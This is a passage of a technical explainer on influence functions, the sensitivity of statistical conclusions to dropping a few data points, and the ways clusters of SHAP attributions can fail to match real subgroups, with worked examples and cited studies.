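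One more experiment has consequences for cheaper methods. Feldman and Zhang trained a network once on all of CIFAR-100, froze everything except the last layer, and repeated the analysis by retraining only that layer. The number of images with a memorisation score above 0.25 fell from 18,099 to 38. The frozen layers had already placed each memorised image close to others with the same label, so the last layer had nothing left to memorise. Many influence estimates use only the last layer to save time, including the influence functions in the CIFAR-10 comparison above, and they could miss memorised examples for the same reason. (TracIn used only the last layer there too, but at several points in training.)

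### When the same outliers explain every prediction

In the regression example, a point's influence on a prediction is its effect on the slope times the test gradient, which is the same for all four points. The outlier has the largest effect on the slope, so it has the largest influence on every prediction. Something similar happens in larger models. Garima and colleagues removed misclassified training examples from their lists before showing the lists, because these examples strongly influenced many different predictions and did little to explain any one of them.

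Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, measured the overlap. They found the most helpful training image for each of 10,000 test images from CIFAR-10, and only 2,279 different training images came up. Their solution is to limit how much an example may change the model overall. If we can reweight one example, but the parameters may move by at most $\delta$, the weight can be at most $\delta / \|H^{-1} g_z\|$. The example with the largest effect under this limit is the one with the largest

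$$\frac{|I(z, z_{\text{test}})|}{\|H^{-1} g_z\|}$$

A second version limits the expected change in the model's loss instead of the parameters, and divides by the square root of self-influence, $\sqrt{I(z,z)}$.

Dividing each influence by the length of the parameter change makes the score depend on the direction of the change but not its size. Suppose a model has two parameters, and deleting typical example A would move them by (2, 0), deleting typical example B by (0, 2), and deleting an outlier by (5, 5). For a test case with gradient (1, 0), the influences are 2, 0 and 5, so the outlier ranks first. It also ranks first for a test case with gradient (0, 1). After dividing by the lengths 2, 2 and 7.07, the scores for the first test case are 1, 0 and 0.71, so A ranks first. For the second test case, B ranks first.

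The table compares the two scores on real images, using the version that limits the parameters. The last three rows come from deleting the top training image for each of 100 random test images and retraining.

| | Influence | RelatIF |
|---|---|---|
| Different top images for 10,000 test images, CIFAR-10 | 2,279 | 8,264 |
| Different top images for 10,000 test images, MNIST | 2,704 | 8,582 |
| Mean probability the model gives the top image's label, CIFAR-10 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
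| Change in loss on the test image, MNIST | 0.0106 | 0.0084 |
| Change in loss over the training set, MNIST | 0.879 | 0.080 |
| Change in parameters, MNIST | 0.039 | 0.004 |

The examples that RelatIF selects have almost as much effect on the test image and about a tenth of the effect on everything else. The difference in effect on the test image, 0.0106 against 0.0084, is within the sampling error. In another experiment, a model guessed the language of a surname. The top influences on the Russian name Vasyukov were Russian names the model had mistaken for Japanese, such as Bakai, while RelatIF selected names ending in "kov", such as Gasyukov.

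RelatIF is better for explaining one prediction, but an analyst hunting outliers wants the information it removes. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2023) faced this problem in *Class based Influence Functions for Error Detection* when looking for wrong labels in text datasets. They scored each example by its average influence on a set of clean examples. A clean example with a very long gradient can dominate the average. Gradient cosine similarity, one of the methods they tested, prevents this by ignoring the lengths of both gradients. But mislabelled examples tend to have long gradients, so ignoring length also discards a useful sign of errors, and this method did worse than the other class-based methods when they checked a larger share of the data. Nguyen and colleagues suggest normalising only the clean example's gradient, which seems sensible, but they leave testing this to future work.

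They also found that influence between examples of different classes is mostly noise. Its values cluster around zero and are as likely to be negative as positive, whereas clean examples of the same class almost always help each other. Averaging influence within each class and using the lowest average made detection more accurate. Because the gradients of different classes are nearly perpendicular, clustering training examples by their influence on each other would probably recover the class labels before any less obvious subgroups.

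### How accurate are the estimates?

The derivation assumes that training reaches a unique minimum and that the loss curves upwards in every direction. Neural networks satisfy neither condition. Koh and Liang tested the formula on a convolutional network that hadn't converged, and the predicted and actual changes in loss still had a correlation of 0.86, though the network had only 2,616 parameters.

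Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested a wider range of networks. On Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers, they ranked training examples by estimated influence and by the actual effect of deleting them and retraining. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.97 for a small network trained with weight decay, which penalises large parameters, and 0.51 without it. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and deeper networks also had lower correlations. The results varied a lot between test cases.

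Without weight decay, the Hessian had no inverse, so Basu and colleagues used damping, which adds a small constant to the curvature in every direction. Damping affects outliers much more than typical examples. Their constant was 0.001, while Barshan and colleagues used 0.1 for CIFAR-10. In a direction with a curvature of 1, the two constants multiply a gradient by about 1.0 and 0.9. In a nearly flat direction with a curvature of 0.0001, they multiply it by about 900 and 10. The choice of constant can therefore affect whether a rare example ranks as an extreme, so it is worth repeating the ranking with a different one.

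Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiment 50 times and found no significant effect of width or depth. They noted that Basu and colleagues had reported no statistical tests. On larger networks and image datasets, however, they too saw the correlation fall sharply. They suspect the problem lies in the retraining used to measure the true effect of removing an example. This retraining starts from the trained parameters and leaves out one example. On MNIST, the loss jumped around during retraining, which suggests that the network left its old minimum and settled in another. The measured "true" effect would then include the difference between the two minima, which has little to do with the missing example.

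This defence is limited, because if retraining is that unpredictable, you still can't use the influence score to predict what would happen if you deleted the example and trained again.

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) offers a better defence, which is that the estimates answer a different question. The function they approximate has the forbidding name of proximal Bregman response function. Let $\theta^s$ be the trained parameters, wherever training happened to stop. The function gives the parameters that minimise

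$$\frac1n \sum_i D_i(\theta, \theta^s) + \epsilon L(z, \theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \|\theta - \theta^s\|^2$$

where $D_i$ measures how far the output on training example $i$ has moved from the trained network's output, and $\lambda$ is the damping. With a negative $\epsilon$, this finds the parameters that fit $z$ worse while changing the other outputs and the parameters as little as possible. It is more like making the existing network forget one example than like training a new network without it.

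That is probably good enough for finding suspicious examples. An example whose influence can't be removed without large changes to the network is worth looking at, whatever effect retraining would have. *Provably robust learning of regression neural networks using β-divergences* (2026) likewise treats the function as suitable for identifying influential or mislabelled observations. But a claim such as "without these ten patients, the model would treat women differently" requires retraining.

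Research on larger models has adopted this interpretation. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses it to apply influence functions to language models, with a damped approximation of the Hessian. *Steering by Influence* (2026) uses influence to weight the data for activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour through its internal activations. It argues that correcting for curvature favours examples specific to a concept over those that disturb the whole model. But the correction does this by magnifying the flat directions, which also gives a lone outlier a high score.

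A ranking can also depend on the random seed, which sets the network's starting parameters and the order of the training data. Feldman and Zhang compared two independent sets of 2,000 networks on CIFAR-100. The memorisation scores were almost the same, and about 82% of the high-influence pairs in each set also appeared in the other. Scores from other network designs with similar accuracy were close too. But these scores are averages over 2,000 networks, so their agreement doesn't show that a ranking from one network would stay the same after retraining. Basu and colleagues found that on ImageNet even the measured effect of deleting an example and retraining was noisy. With a single network, an analyst can't tell whether an example scored high because it is unusual or because of chance in that training run. It therefore makes sense to train at least a few networks and see which examples stay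 near the top.

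## How far can a few extreme points change the result?

In the four-point regression above, deleting the outlier raised the slope from 1 to 2. A single point has less weight in a larger dataset, but it can still change the fitted model, the background sample, the summary of the scores and the clusters.

### The fitted model

An attribution explains the trained model. If a handful of training cases determine whether a linear model gives a feature a positive or negative weight, they also determine the sign of that feature's SHAP value for everyone.

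Deleting every possible small set of cases and refitting would reveal such a handful, but there are far too many sets. With 400 cases there are over a billion sets of four, which would take 33 years at one second per fit. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2021), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, take a shortcut through influence scores:

1. Fit the model and pick a conclusion to test, such as the sign of a coefficient.
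2. Use the influence formula to estimate how far deleting each case would move the coefficient.
3. Sort the cases and add up the most adverse scores until the total is large enough to flip the conclusion.
4. Delete those cases, refit the model and see whether the conclusion really flips.

Refitting the model matters because the scores are only approximate. If the model refitted without those cases gives the opposite answer, the conclusion depends on them, even if the scores were crude. Otherwise, removing some other small set might still reverse the conclusion.

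Broderick and colleagues tried this on a trial of about 16,500 households in Mexico, some of which got better access to small loans while the rest were a control group. The estimated effect on business profit was −4.55 dollars a fortnight, with a standard error of 5.88. According to the influence scores, removing one particular household would raise the effect by 4.95. When they removed that household, 0.006% of the data, the effect became +0.4. Removing 15 households (0.09%) raised it to 7.03 with a standard error of 2.55, a statistically significant result in the opposite direction.

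The first reversal is less dramatic than it sounds, because the original estimate of −4.55 was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The drop in the standard error is more striking. Removing the one household cut it from 5.88 to 3.19, so that household accounted for about 70% of the estimate's variance.

Removing a few points can also change a conclusion when none of them is extreme. In a study of Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes, the outcome was a yes-or-no answer, so no one could have an extreme value of it. Coverage raised the share of people whose health was not poor by 9.9 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.8. Removing 155 people (0.66%) brought this effect to about zero, and removing 219 (0.94%) produced a significant effect in the opposite direction.

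Broderick and colleagues explain this with a simple decomposition. By their approximation, the largest change from dropping a share $\alpha$ of the data is

$$\text{change} = \sigma \, T_\alpha$$

where $\sigma$ measures how widely the influence scores vary, and $T_\alpha$ depends on the shape of their distribution. For a normal distribution and $\alpha = 1\%$, $T_\alpha$ is 0.0266. The standard error is $\sigma/\sqrt N$, so with 10,000 cases, dropping the worst 1% moves the estimate by 2.7 standard errors. With a million cases it moves it by 27. More data shrinks the standard error but doesn't protect the conclusion from losing the worst 1%.

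This is more worrying if something like the worst case could happen. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) compares worst-case with random deletion of data from Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by people's votes. Dropping a hand-picked 0.00348% of the votes changed the top-ranked model, but dropping a random 1% left it in place in 77% of trials. So the metric is a good warning when the sample may be missing a particular kind of person or a few records may be wrong, but it doesn't show that the original conclusion is false.

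The method also requires a model whose parameters change smoothly as the case weights change, so it doesn't work for the tree models used in many SHAP analyses. For those, the analyst has to delete cases and retrain the model.

### Outliers that hide each other

Adding up the scores assumes that the effect of deleting two cases is the sum of their separate effects. This fails badly when two outliers sit in the same place. Take a line through the origin, fitted to 100 ordinary points with $\sum x^2 = 100$ and $\sum xy = -100$, so that their slope is −1. Now add two outliers, both at (100, 100). The slope is $\sum xy / \sum x^2$, which gives:

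| Outliers deleted | Calculation | Slope | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19,900 / 20,100 | 0.990 | |
| One | 9,900 / 10,100 | 0.980 | −0.010 |
| Both | −100 / 100 | −1.000 | −1.990 |

Deleting either outlier alone barely moves the line, because the other one keeps it in place. An analyst who added the effects of the two single deletions would expect a change of 0.02 from deleting both, about a hundredth of the actual change. Statisticians call this masking. Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, prove that as such a pair moves further away, the sum of the single-deletion effects shrinks to zero, regardless of the effect of deleting both points.

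The remedy is to delete one point, refit, score all the points again and repeat. Once the first outlier is deleted, the second has an effect of 1.98 and is easy to detect. Huang and colleagues compared this greedy procedure with two methods that add up the points' separate effects, one using influence scores and the other using exact single deletions. In every dataset in the table, deleting a certain set of less than 1% of the points reverses the sign of a regression coefficient. A method fails if the sign stays the same after the points it selected are deleted.

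| Data | Points to remove | Coefficient before and after | Sum of influence scores | Sum of single deletions | Greedy removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, one distant outlier | 1 of 1,001 | 1, −1 | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Simulated, small distant group | 10 of 1,010 | 0.52, −0.99 | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Simulated, main group with little spread in $x$ | 10 of 1,010 | 7.40, −1.04 | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
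| Activity of two genes in mouse cells | 172 of 65,539 | 0.536, −0.003 | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| House price and pool area | 3 of 340 | 208, −7 | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Body measurements of sparrows | 1 of about 130 | −0.69, 0.40 | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

The failure in the first row is strange because there is no second outlier to mask the first. The single outlier, at (1,000,000, 1,000,000), pulls the line so close to itself that its residual almost vanishes, and so does its influence score. An outlier can therefore be too extreme for its influence score to detect. A scatter plot would reveal it at once, and Huang and colleagues recommend plotting the data as well as running the check.

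Researchers have built artificial datasets on which greedy removal fails, but Huang and colleagues found no realistic case where the version with exact deletions failed. It is also fast enough for linear regression, taking 76 seconds with 75,000 cases and 50 features, compared with 0.03 seconds for the influence scores. Refitting after every deletion is impractical for a neural network that takes a day to train, so masking is much harder to rule out there.

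In the mouse data, one of the two genes is inactive in 99.5% of the cells, so the slope depends almost entirely on the few cells where it is active. Those cells could well be a distinct cell type, in which case they are the most interesting part of the data and deleting them would be a mistake.

### The background sample

Suppose a model correctly adds 2 points to a patient's score per milligram of a drug. The background sample has 100 patients with a mean dose of 6 mg, so a patient on 8 mg gets a SHAP value of +4 and a patient on 4 mg gets −4. Then someone mistypes one background patient's dose as 600 mg instead of 6. The background mean rises to 11.94 mg, and the two SHAP values become −7.88 and −15.88.

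In general, changing one of $K$ background values from $b$ to $b'$ shifts the SHAP value of that feature by

$$-\frac{\beta_i\,(b' - b)}{K}$$

for every case. Here, each patient loses 11.88 points. The differences between patients stay the same, so clustering these scores would give the same groups as before. But the dose would shoot up a ranking by mean absolute SHAP value, and nearly every patient would seem to be on an unusually low dose.

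When a model has interactions, an extreme point in the background sample can also change the differences between patients' SHAP values. In the earlier model $f = x_1 x_2$, where $x_2$ equals 1 in 5% of cases, the SHAP value of $x_1$ was $0.525\,x_1$ for that 5% and $0.025\,x_1$ for everyone else. Suppose the background sample has 100 cases, and one of them has $x_1 = 0$ and a missing $x_2$ that the database stores as 99. The background mean of $x_2$ rises from 0.05 to 1.04, and the two SHAP values become $1.02\,x_1$ and $0.52\,x_1$. The ratio between them falls from 21 to about 2, although the model hasn't changed and still ignores $x_1$ when $x_2 = 0$.

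An analyst could avoid this by using the feature medians as a single reference case, because one wrong value would hardly change a median. But the median of a rare yes-or-no feature is always 0, so the reference case doesn't represent the rare group. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) points out that tabular data rarely have a neutral reference point.

*RelShap* (2026), by contrast, states that the choice of reference data has a negligible effect as long as its distribution matches the training data. This is reasonable for a large, clean sample. But reference data that includes a mistyped dose from the training data would still meet this condition, and a small random sample matches the training data only roughly.

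### Running SHAP twice

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured how much that roughness matters. They trained several kinds of model on four datasets. Keeping each model fixed, they computed SHAP values five times, each with a different background sample of 100 cases, and compared the runs in pairs. The table shows how often the top-ranked feature differed between two runs for one model, a neural network designed for tabular data, with random background samples.

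| Dataset | People explained | Two runs disagree on the top feature | Not all five runs agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 198 | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 79 | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 9,000 | 42.9% | 67.7% |

The last row is alarming for a lender that has to tell people the main reason for a decision. On that dataset, the set of top three features also differed in 49% of pairs. Increasing the background sample from 100 to 1,600 cases reduced this to 19%.

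The scores moved very little, but when several features have nearly equal scores, a tiny shift is enough to reorder them. A feature with an extreme score would probably keep its rank, so these results cast more doubt on the rankings of middling features than on those of extreme ones.

Explanations for individual cases can vary much more between runs than the average suggests. One applicant in the German data had a predicted 94% probability of being a bad credit risk. Over five runs, the score for the size of the loan ranged from 0.018 to 0.088 and its rank from first to sixth. No feature made the top three in more than three of the runs. For the median applicant, three features made the top three in at least four runs.

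SHAP estimates can also vary by chance because the usual software evaluates only some of the possible sets of known features when there are many. Hwang and colleagues don't fully separate this variation from the variation due to the background. But Give Me Some Credit has only ten features, and their budget of 1,024 sets covers every combination, so the variation there almost certainly comes from the background.

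Time series have a similar problem. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026), which proposes a competing method, took one test case from each of four datasets and changed the background ten times, keeping everything else fixed. KernelSHAP, a standard general-purpose estimator, gave the most variable attributions of the six explainers compared.

Hwang and colleagues summarised the training data with k-means and used the 100 cluster centres, weighted by cluster size, as the background. The runs then agreed closely with each other, but the SHAP values were often far from those computed with the full training data as the background. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from the full-background top three in 89% of comparisons, against 6% for random samples.

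This happens because a model's prediction for an average case can differ from its average prediction. If $f(x) = x^2$ and the background cases are −1 and 1, the average prediction is 1, but a single centre at 0 gives a prediction of 0. In a linear model the two would be equal, and k-means would do almost no harm. Hwang and colleagues describe the k-means values as answers to a different question rather than errors. That is fair, but most analysts probably don't realise they are asking a different question, and the close agreement between runs could easily give them false reassurance.

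### The summary over cases

Even with a fixed model and background, a ranking by maximum depends on one case per feature. The bootstrap shows how fragile this is. It imitates collecting the data again by drawing $n$ cases at random from the original $n$, with replacement, so that some cases appear several times and others not at all. The chance that all $n$ draws miss the case with the largest score is

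$$\left(1 - \frac1n\right)^n \approx e^{-1} \approx 0.37$$

The largest value is therefore absent from about 37% of bootstrap samples, whether the dataset has a hundred cases or a million.

Suppose a feature has a score of 10 in one case out of 1,000 and 0 in the rest. Its maximum is 10 in 63% of bootstrap samples and 0 in the other 37%, which omit that case. If ten cases score 10, the chance that a bootstrap sample omits them all is about 1 in 23,000.

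The mean isn't much more stable for the lone case, because a bootstrap sample may contain that case once, twice or never, making the mean score 0.01, 0.02 or 0. The median is stable, but it is 0 in both datasets, so it doesn't reveal the lone case or the ten cases. A simple alternative is to count the cases whose score exceeds some threshold, which gives 1 in one dataset and 10 in the other.

Lists of top results are similarly fragile because a small change can move an item across the cut-off. In *Could Dropping a Few Cells Change the Takeaways from Differential Expression?*, Shiffman, Giordano and Broderick (2023) studied a comparison of gene activity in cells from people with and without ulcerative colitis. Biologists usually summarise such a comparison as a list of the ten most affected sets of genes. Dropping one cell out of more than 1,000 could change two or three of the ten, and dropping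 1% to 2% of the cells could change at least half.

### The clusters

K-means is very sensitive to outliers because it minimises the sum of squared distances to the cluster centres. Suppose nine patients have SHAP values of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 100 for one feature, and we ask for two clusters. The real groups are the 0s and the 1s, and the 100 comes from a typing error.

| Clusters | Centres | Sum of squared distances |
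|---|---|---|
| {0s} and {1s, 100} | 0 and 20.8 | 7,840.8 |
| {0s, 1s} and {100} | 0.5 and 100 | 2 |

K-means puts the point at 100 in its own cluster and merges the two real groups. This happens even if we start with well-chosen centres, at 0 and 1. The point at 100 first joins the 1s and moves their centre to 20.8. The 1s are now closer to the centre at 0, so they switch to that cluster, which leaves the point at 100 in a cluster by itself.

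A much smaller outlier than 100 would have the same effect. If its value is $M$, the within-cluster sum of squares is $0.8\,(M-1)^2$ with the real groups kept apart and 2 with them merged, so k-means merges them once $M$ exceeds about 2.6. Asking for three clusters would solve the problem here, but with a second outlier at 200, k-means would merge the groups again.

A bootstrap sample of these nine patients omits the 100 about 35% of the time, and k-means then nearly always separates the 0s from the 1s. An analyst who checks cluster stability by repeating the clustering on resampled data would therefore notice that something is wrong.

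### Trimming, medians and density-based clustering

Trimming, which removes the most extreme values before the analysis, would fix this example, but it isn't reliable for the fitted model, because a case's influence depends on its inputs as well as its outcome. In a study of cash payments to poor families in Mexico, researchers had trimmed the largest consumption figures among ineligible neighbours because they feared these would dominate the result. Broderick and colleagues found that the result for these neighbours was still much more sensitive to dropping a few households than the untrimmed result for the poor families.

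Replacing the means in k-means with medians helps only a little. The algorithm then minimises the sum of absolute distances, which is 4 if we merge the real groups and $M - 1$ if we keep them apart. It merges them once $M$ exceeds 5, compared with 2.6 for means, so a value of 100 still gets its own cluster. The median makes each centre robust, but one distant point can still take up a whole cluster. Capping the scores at 2 would work better here because it keeps all nine patients and recovers the two groups, but we would need to know the groups already to choose 2.

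Density-based clustering is better suited to this kind of data. HDBSCAN can find the 0s and the 1s and leave the 100 unassigned, as long as the minimum cluster size is no more than four. With a real dataset, though, an analyst might set the minimum at 20 to avoid getting many tiny clusters. Eight patients with almost identical SHAP values would then go unassigned or end up inside a larger cluster.

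This is a serious drawback for someone looking for rare groups. The four children in Koh and Liang's hospital data and the eight minority images in Delzer and Bender's experiments were both groups small enough to be lost this way. Trimming the top 1% of 1,000 cases would delete an entire rare group of ten if its members had the most extreme scores. Shiffman and colleagues note that a dataset's idiosyncrasies may be biological subpopulations or technical artefacts, and that highly influential points can reveal interesting structure in the data.

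So it makes sense to use robust methods to find the main groups, but to keep a list of every case they trim or leave unassigned. The analyst can then check those cases in the original records. A dose of 600 mg is probably a typing error, while eight patients with the same rare diagnosis may be a subgroup.

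## When do clusters of attributions fail to match real subgroups?

Clusters of attributions may not match any real subgroup, even if an analyst has corrected the typing errors and the clusters persist under resampling. A real subgroup is a set of cases set apart by something other than the model, such as a gap in their measurements or a different cause of illness. Clusters can form without one for reasons that range from the shape of the model's rule to the way a plot is drawn.

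### Thresholds in the model

Let a feature $x$ be spread evenly between −1 and 1, and suppose the model returns 1 if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The average prediction is 0.5, and $x$ is the only feature, so its SHAP value is the prediction minus 0.5:

$$\phi(x) = \begin{cases} +0.5 & \text{if } x > 0 \\ -0.5 & \text{if } x \le 0 \end{cases}$$

Every case lands on one of two points, so any clustering algorithm will find two perfect clusters. But the cases at −0.01 and 0.01 fall into different clusters even though they are almost identical, while the cases at 0.01 and 0.99 fall into the same cluster. Resampling wouldn't reveal the problem, because the same two clusters would appear every time.

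Each extra feature can double the number of clusters. Suppose a model adds 4 points if $x_1$ is positive, 2 if $x_2$ is and 1 if $x_3$ is, and that the features are independent and each positive half the time. Their SHAP values are then ±2, ±1 and ±0.5, which makes eight clusters. Ten such features would make 1,024. Because the weights differ, the eight clusters also look like a hierarchy. K-means with two clusters splits the data on $x_1$, and with four clusters it splits on $x_1$ and $x_2$. An analyst could easily mistake this for a disease with two types, each with its own subtypes.

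Tree models are prone to producing clusters that don't match real subgroups because they compare features with cut-offs, so their output changes in steps. Lin and Fukuyama found that a single decision tree's SHAP values clustered by leaf on all three of their datasets. XGBoost's many trees usually make the steps smaller, but a large step still leaves a gap in the SHAP values. Tree models are also popular for practical reasons. For example, Schulz and colleagues chose a random forest because its SHAP values can be computed particularly efficiently.

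Lin and Fukuyama call XGBoost a great candidate for finding subgroups, partly because its tree structure encourages clustering. This recommendation is doubtful because a model that encourages clustering will also produce clusters where there are no groups. Their simulation comes closest to testing this directly. The inputs contained no groups, but the SHAP values formed four clusters. They counted this as a success because the clusters matched the rule that assigned the classes.

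Smooth models can have the same problem. Suppose the predicted probability is $1/(1 + e^{-30x})$, which rises steeply but has no jump. About 90% of the SHAP values lie within 0.05 of either +0.5 or −0.5, so they look like two clusters. If the analyst explains the log-odds, $30x$, instead, the SHAP values spread evenly from −30 to 30. Clusters that disappear when the scale changes can't be groups of patients. A tree's jump remains on any scale, so for a tree the analyst can plot the raw feature and check for a gap at the cluster boundary.

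### Clusters that repeat the prediction

Because SHAP values add up to the prediction minus the average, two cases with very different predictions can't have similar SHAP values. If the predictions differ by $\Delta$ and the model has $d$ features, the distance between the SHAP values has a lower limit:

$$\|\phi(x) - \phi(y)\| \ge \frac{|\Delta|}{\sqrt d}$$

If a model has four features and two of its predictions are 6 apart, their SHAP values are at least 3 apart. A confident classifier, whose predictions bunch near two values, will tend to produce at least two clusters of SHAP values for this reason alone.

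Lin and Fukuyama averaged the SHAP values within each of their eight XGBoost clusters in the Alzheimer's data. The averages fell into three groups that matched the three diagnoses. They had trained the model to predict those diagnoses, so only the finer divisions between the clusters could show something new.

A dominant feature has a similar effect. Suppose the SHAP values of age have a standard deviation of 1, and those of nine other features have one of 0.1 each. Age then accounts for 92% of the average squared distance between patients, and k-means will mostly split them into age bands. *Shapley-based Explainable AI for Clustering Applications in Fault Diagnosis and Prognosis* (2023) is a likely example. Its clusters of machine health states can be described with one feature, the current operating cycle. The paper cites this as evidence that the clusters are easy to interpret, but an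 engineer could probably have made much the same groups by dividing the cycle count into intervals.

To check whether clusters mostly reflect the prediction or one dominant feature, an analyst can sort the cases by either one and cut the list into as many slices as there are clusters. If the slices closely match the clusters, the clustering has added little. The two kinds of class 3 cases in Lin and Fukuyama's simulation would pass this check, because they had similar predictions but opposite signs on both features. The clusters of brain scans from Schulz and colleagues were less successful and barely separated the youngest and oldest participants.

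### Correlated features

When two features carry the same information, either can get the credit for a prediction, and differences in how that credit is divided can look like differences between patients. Suppose a nurse measures every patient's blood pressure twice, the two readings always agree, and we record each as a difference from the average. The model uses the first reading for patients who come in the morning and the second for those who come in the afternoon. Since the readings agree, the time of day doesn't affect anyone's prediction.

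Half the patients come at each time, regardless of their blood pressure. Here are the SHAP values for two patients whose readings are both 4 above average:

| | Morning patient | Afternoon patient |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 4 | 4 |
| Interventional SHAP values of the two readings | 3 and 1 | 1 and 3 |
| Conditional SHAP values of the two readings | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 |

The interventional method detects which reading the model uses, so clustering its values would suggest two kinds of patient with high blood pressure. The conditional method splits the credit evenly between the readings, so it shows no difference. Trees can easily learn rules like this one, because both readings split the data equally well and chance variation in the training data determines which one the tree uses.

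The conditional method can create false clusters too. Suppose the model uses only $x_1$, and a second feature $x_2$ always equals $x_1$ at one hospital but is unrelated to it at another. If an analyst estimates the conditional values separately at each hospital, a patient with $x_1 = 4$ gets scores of 2 and 2 at the first hospital and 4 and 0 at the second. The interventional scores are 4 and 0 at both hospitals.

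Computing both versions is therefore worthwhile, because if a cluster appears in only one of them, correlation is a likely cause. An analyst who reruns the model on altered inputs has to change both blood pressure readings together.

Britton (2019), in *VINE*, found a false subgroup of this kind while clustering curves instead of SHAP values. Each curve tracks how the prediction for one case changes as the analyst varies one feature. On bicycle rental data, the method picked out cases in spring with a month between July and December, for which the model predicted unusually few rentals. Britton points out that this combination is impossible and suggests dropping one of the two features.

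*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on how correlated features affect explanations when the true rule is known. The researchers simulated 81 datasets of 5,000 cases each, varying the number of features, how strongly they were correlated, and the number of nonlinear terms and interactions. They trained a model on each dataset and compared the ranking of features by mean absolute SHAP value with the ranking from the true rule. The two rankings usually agreed well, but their correlation fell to about 0.5 in the worst datasets. Among the data properties they varied, correlation between features was the main cause of the disagreement.

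This experiment tested rankings rather than clusters. No one seems to have directly tested how often correlated features create false clusters, although simulations like these would be a good way to do it.

### Suppressor variables

A suppressor variable has no link to the outcome but helps the model by cancelling noise in another feature. Suppose a skin thermometer reads 1 degree above average for patients with a fever and 1 degree below for everyone else, plus the room's deviation from its usual temperature. A second thermometer measures the room. A linear model can detect fever perfectly by subtracting the room temperature from the skin reading, even though fever is no more common in warm rooms than in cold ones.

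| Room | Patient | Skin reading | SHAP value of skin reading | SHAP value of room temperature | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 degrees warm | Fever | 4 | 4 | −3 | 1 |
| 3 degrees warm | No fever | 2 | 2 | −3 | −1 |
| 3 degrees cold | Fever | −2 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 degrees cold | No fever | −4 | −4 | 3 | −1 |

These are interventional SHAP values. Two patients in the same room are 2 apart, while two patients with the same diagnosis in different rooms are about 8.5 apart. K-means with two clusters would therefore separate the warm rooms from the cold ones. The model applies one rule to everybody, though an analyst might conclude from the clusters that there are two kinds of fever. The sign of this problem is a feature with large SHAP values but no relationship with the outcome when the two are plotted against each other.

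Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived the scores for a more general version with continuous noise. One feature contains the signal and some noise, and the other contains only noise, which is correlated with the noise in the first. If the correlation is 0.8 and the noise variances are 0.8 and 0.5, the best linear model has weights of 0.70 on the informative feature and −0.71 on the suppressor. The interventional SHAP values are these weights times the feature values, so the suppressor gets substantial credit.

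Conditional SHAP values don't solve the problem. Learning the suppressor's value doesn't change the expected prediction on its own, but it does once the informative feature is known, and the Shapley value averages over both orders of adding the features. In Wilming and colleagues' formula, the suppressor's score also depends on the informative feature, which makes it even harder to interpret.

They found the same weakness in LIME (which fits a simple model around one case), integrated gradients and several other methods. An earlier simulation, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), also found that various methods wrongly treated suppressors as important. The methods that do give a suppressor a score of zero use the relationship between the features in the data as well as the model. One scores a feature by how much the average prediction varies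 with it across real cases.

Whether this is a failure depends on what you want to know. Wilming and colleagues count a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) adds that changing a suppressor may have no effect on the real-world outcome. For example, cooling the room would not cure a fever. But the model does use the room temperature, and its predictions would be wrong if the second thermometer broke. A score of zero would hide this from someone maintaining the model, while the non-zero score misleads someone looking for kinds of fever.

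These results concern the scores of single features, and none of the experiments clustered those scores. According to the 2021 simulation paper, how much suppressors matter in practice is hard to estimate and may differ considerably between fields.

### Overfitted models

Suppose each patient's outcome is a coin toss, unrelated to any feature, and a model memorises its training data. It predicts exactly 1 for every patient whose coin came up heads and 0 for the rest. With four features, the inequality above implies that every heads patient's SHAP values are at least 0.5 away from every tails patient's. The SHAP values therefore form two separate groups, which reflect only how the coins landed.

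Lin and Fukuyama's remedy of averaging SHAP values from models trained on other patients helps, but *SHAP-Based Supervised Clustering for Sample Classification and the Generalized Waterfall Plot* goes too far in stating that it ensures the SHAP values don't overfit the noise. For example, suppose the data are divided into five parts, and the model for each part predicts a patient's outcome by copying that of the most similar patient in the other four. Those four parts include the patient's nearest neighbour in about 80% of divisions. Averaged over many divisions, the patient's prediction is therefore at least about 0.8 if that neighbour's coin came up heads and at most about 0.2 if it came up tails. Averaging reduces the gap in the SHAP values but doesn't remove it.

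This would be easy to detect, because the model's accuracy on new patients would be about 50%. A model that has learned some signal and some noise is harder to judge, because it may be fairly accurate even when its smaller clusters come from the noise. Lin and Fukuyama's XGBoost models did well on held-out cases, so memorised noise is probably a minor worry for their main clusters.

Wang and colleagues trained models with accuracies from 70% to 90% and measured how often a change in a single feature moved its SHAP value in the same direction as the true outcome. Their score for this agreement, which runs from 0 to 1, rose by about 0.10 on average for each additional 5 percentage points of accuracy. Clusters built from an inaccurate model's SHAP values would presumably be less reliable too, but the experiment didn't test this.

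### Islands in UMAP and t-SNE plots

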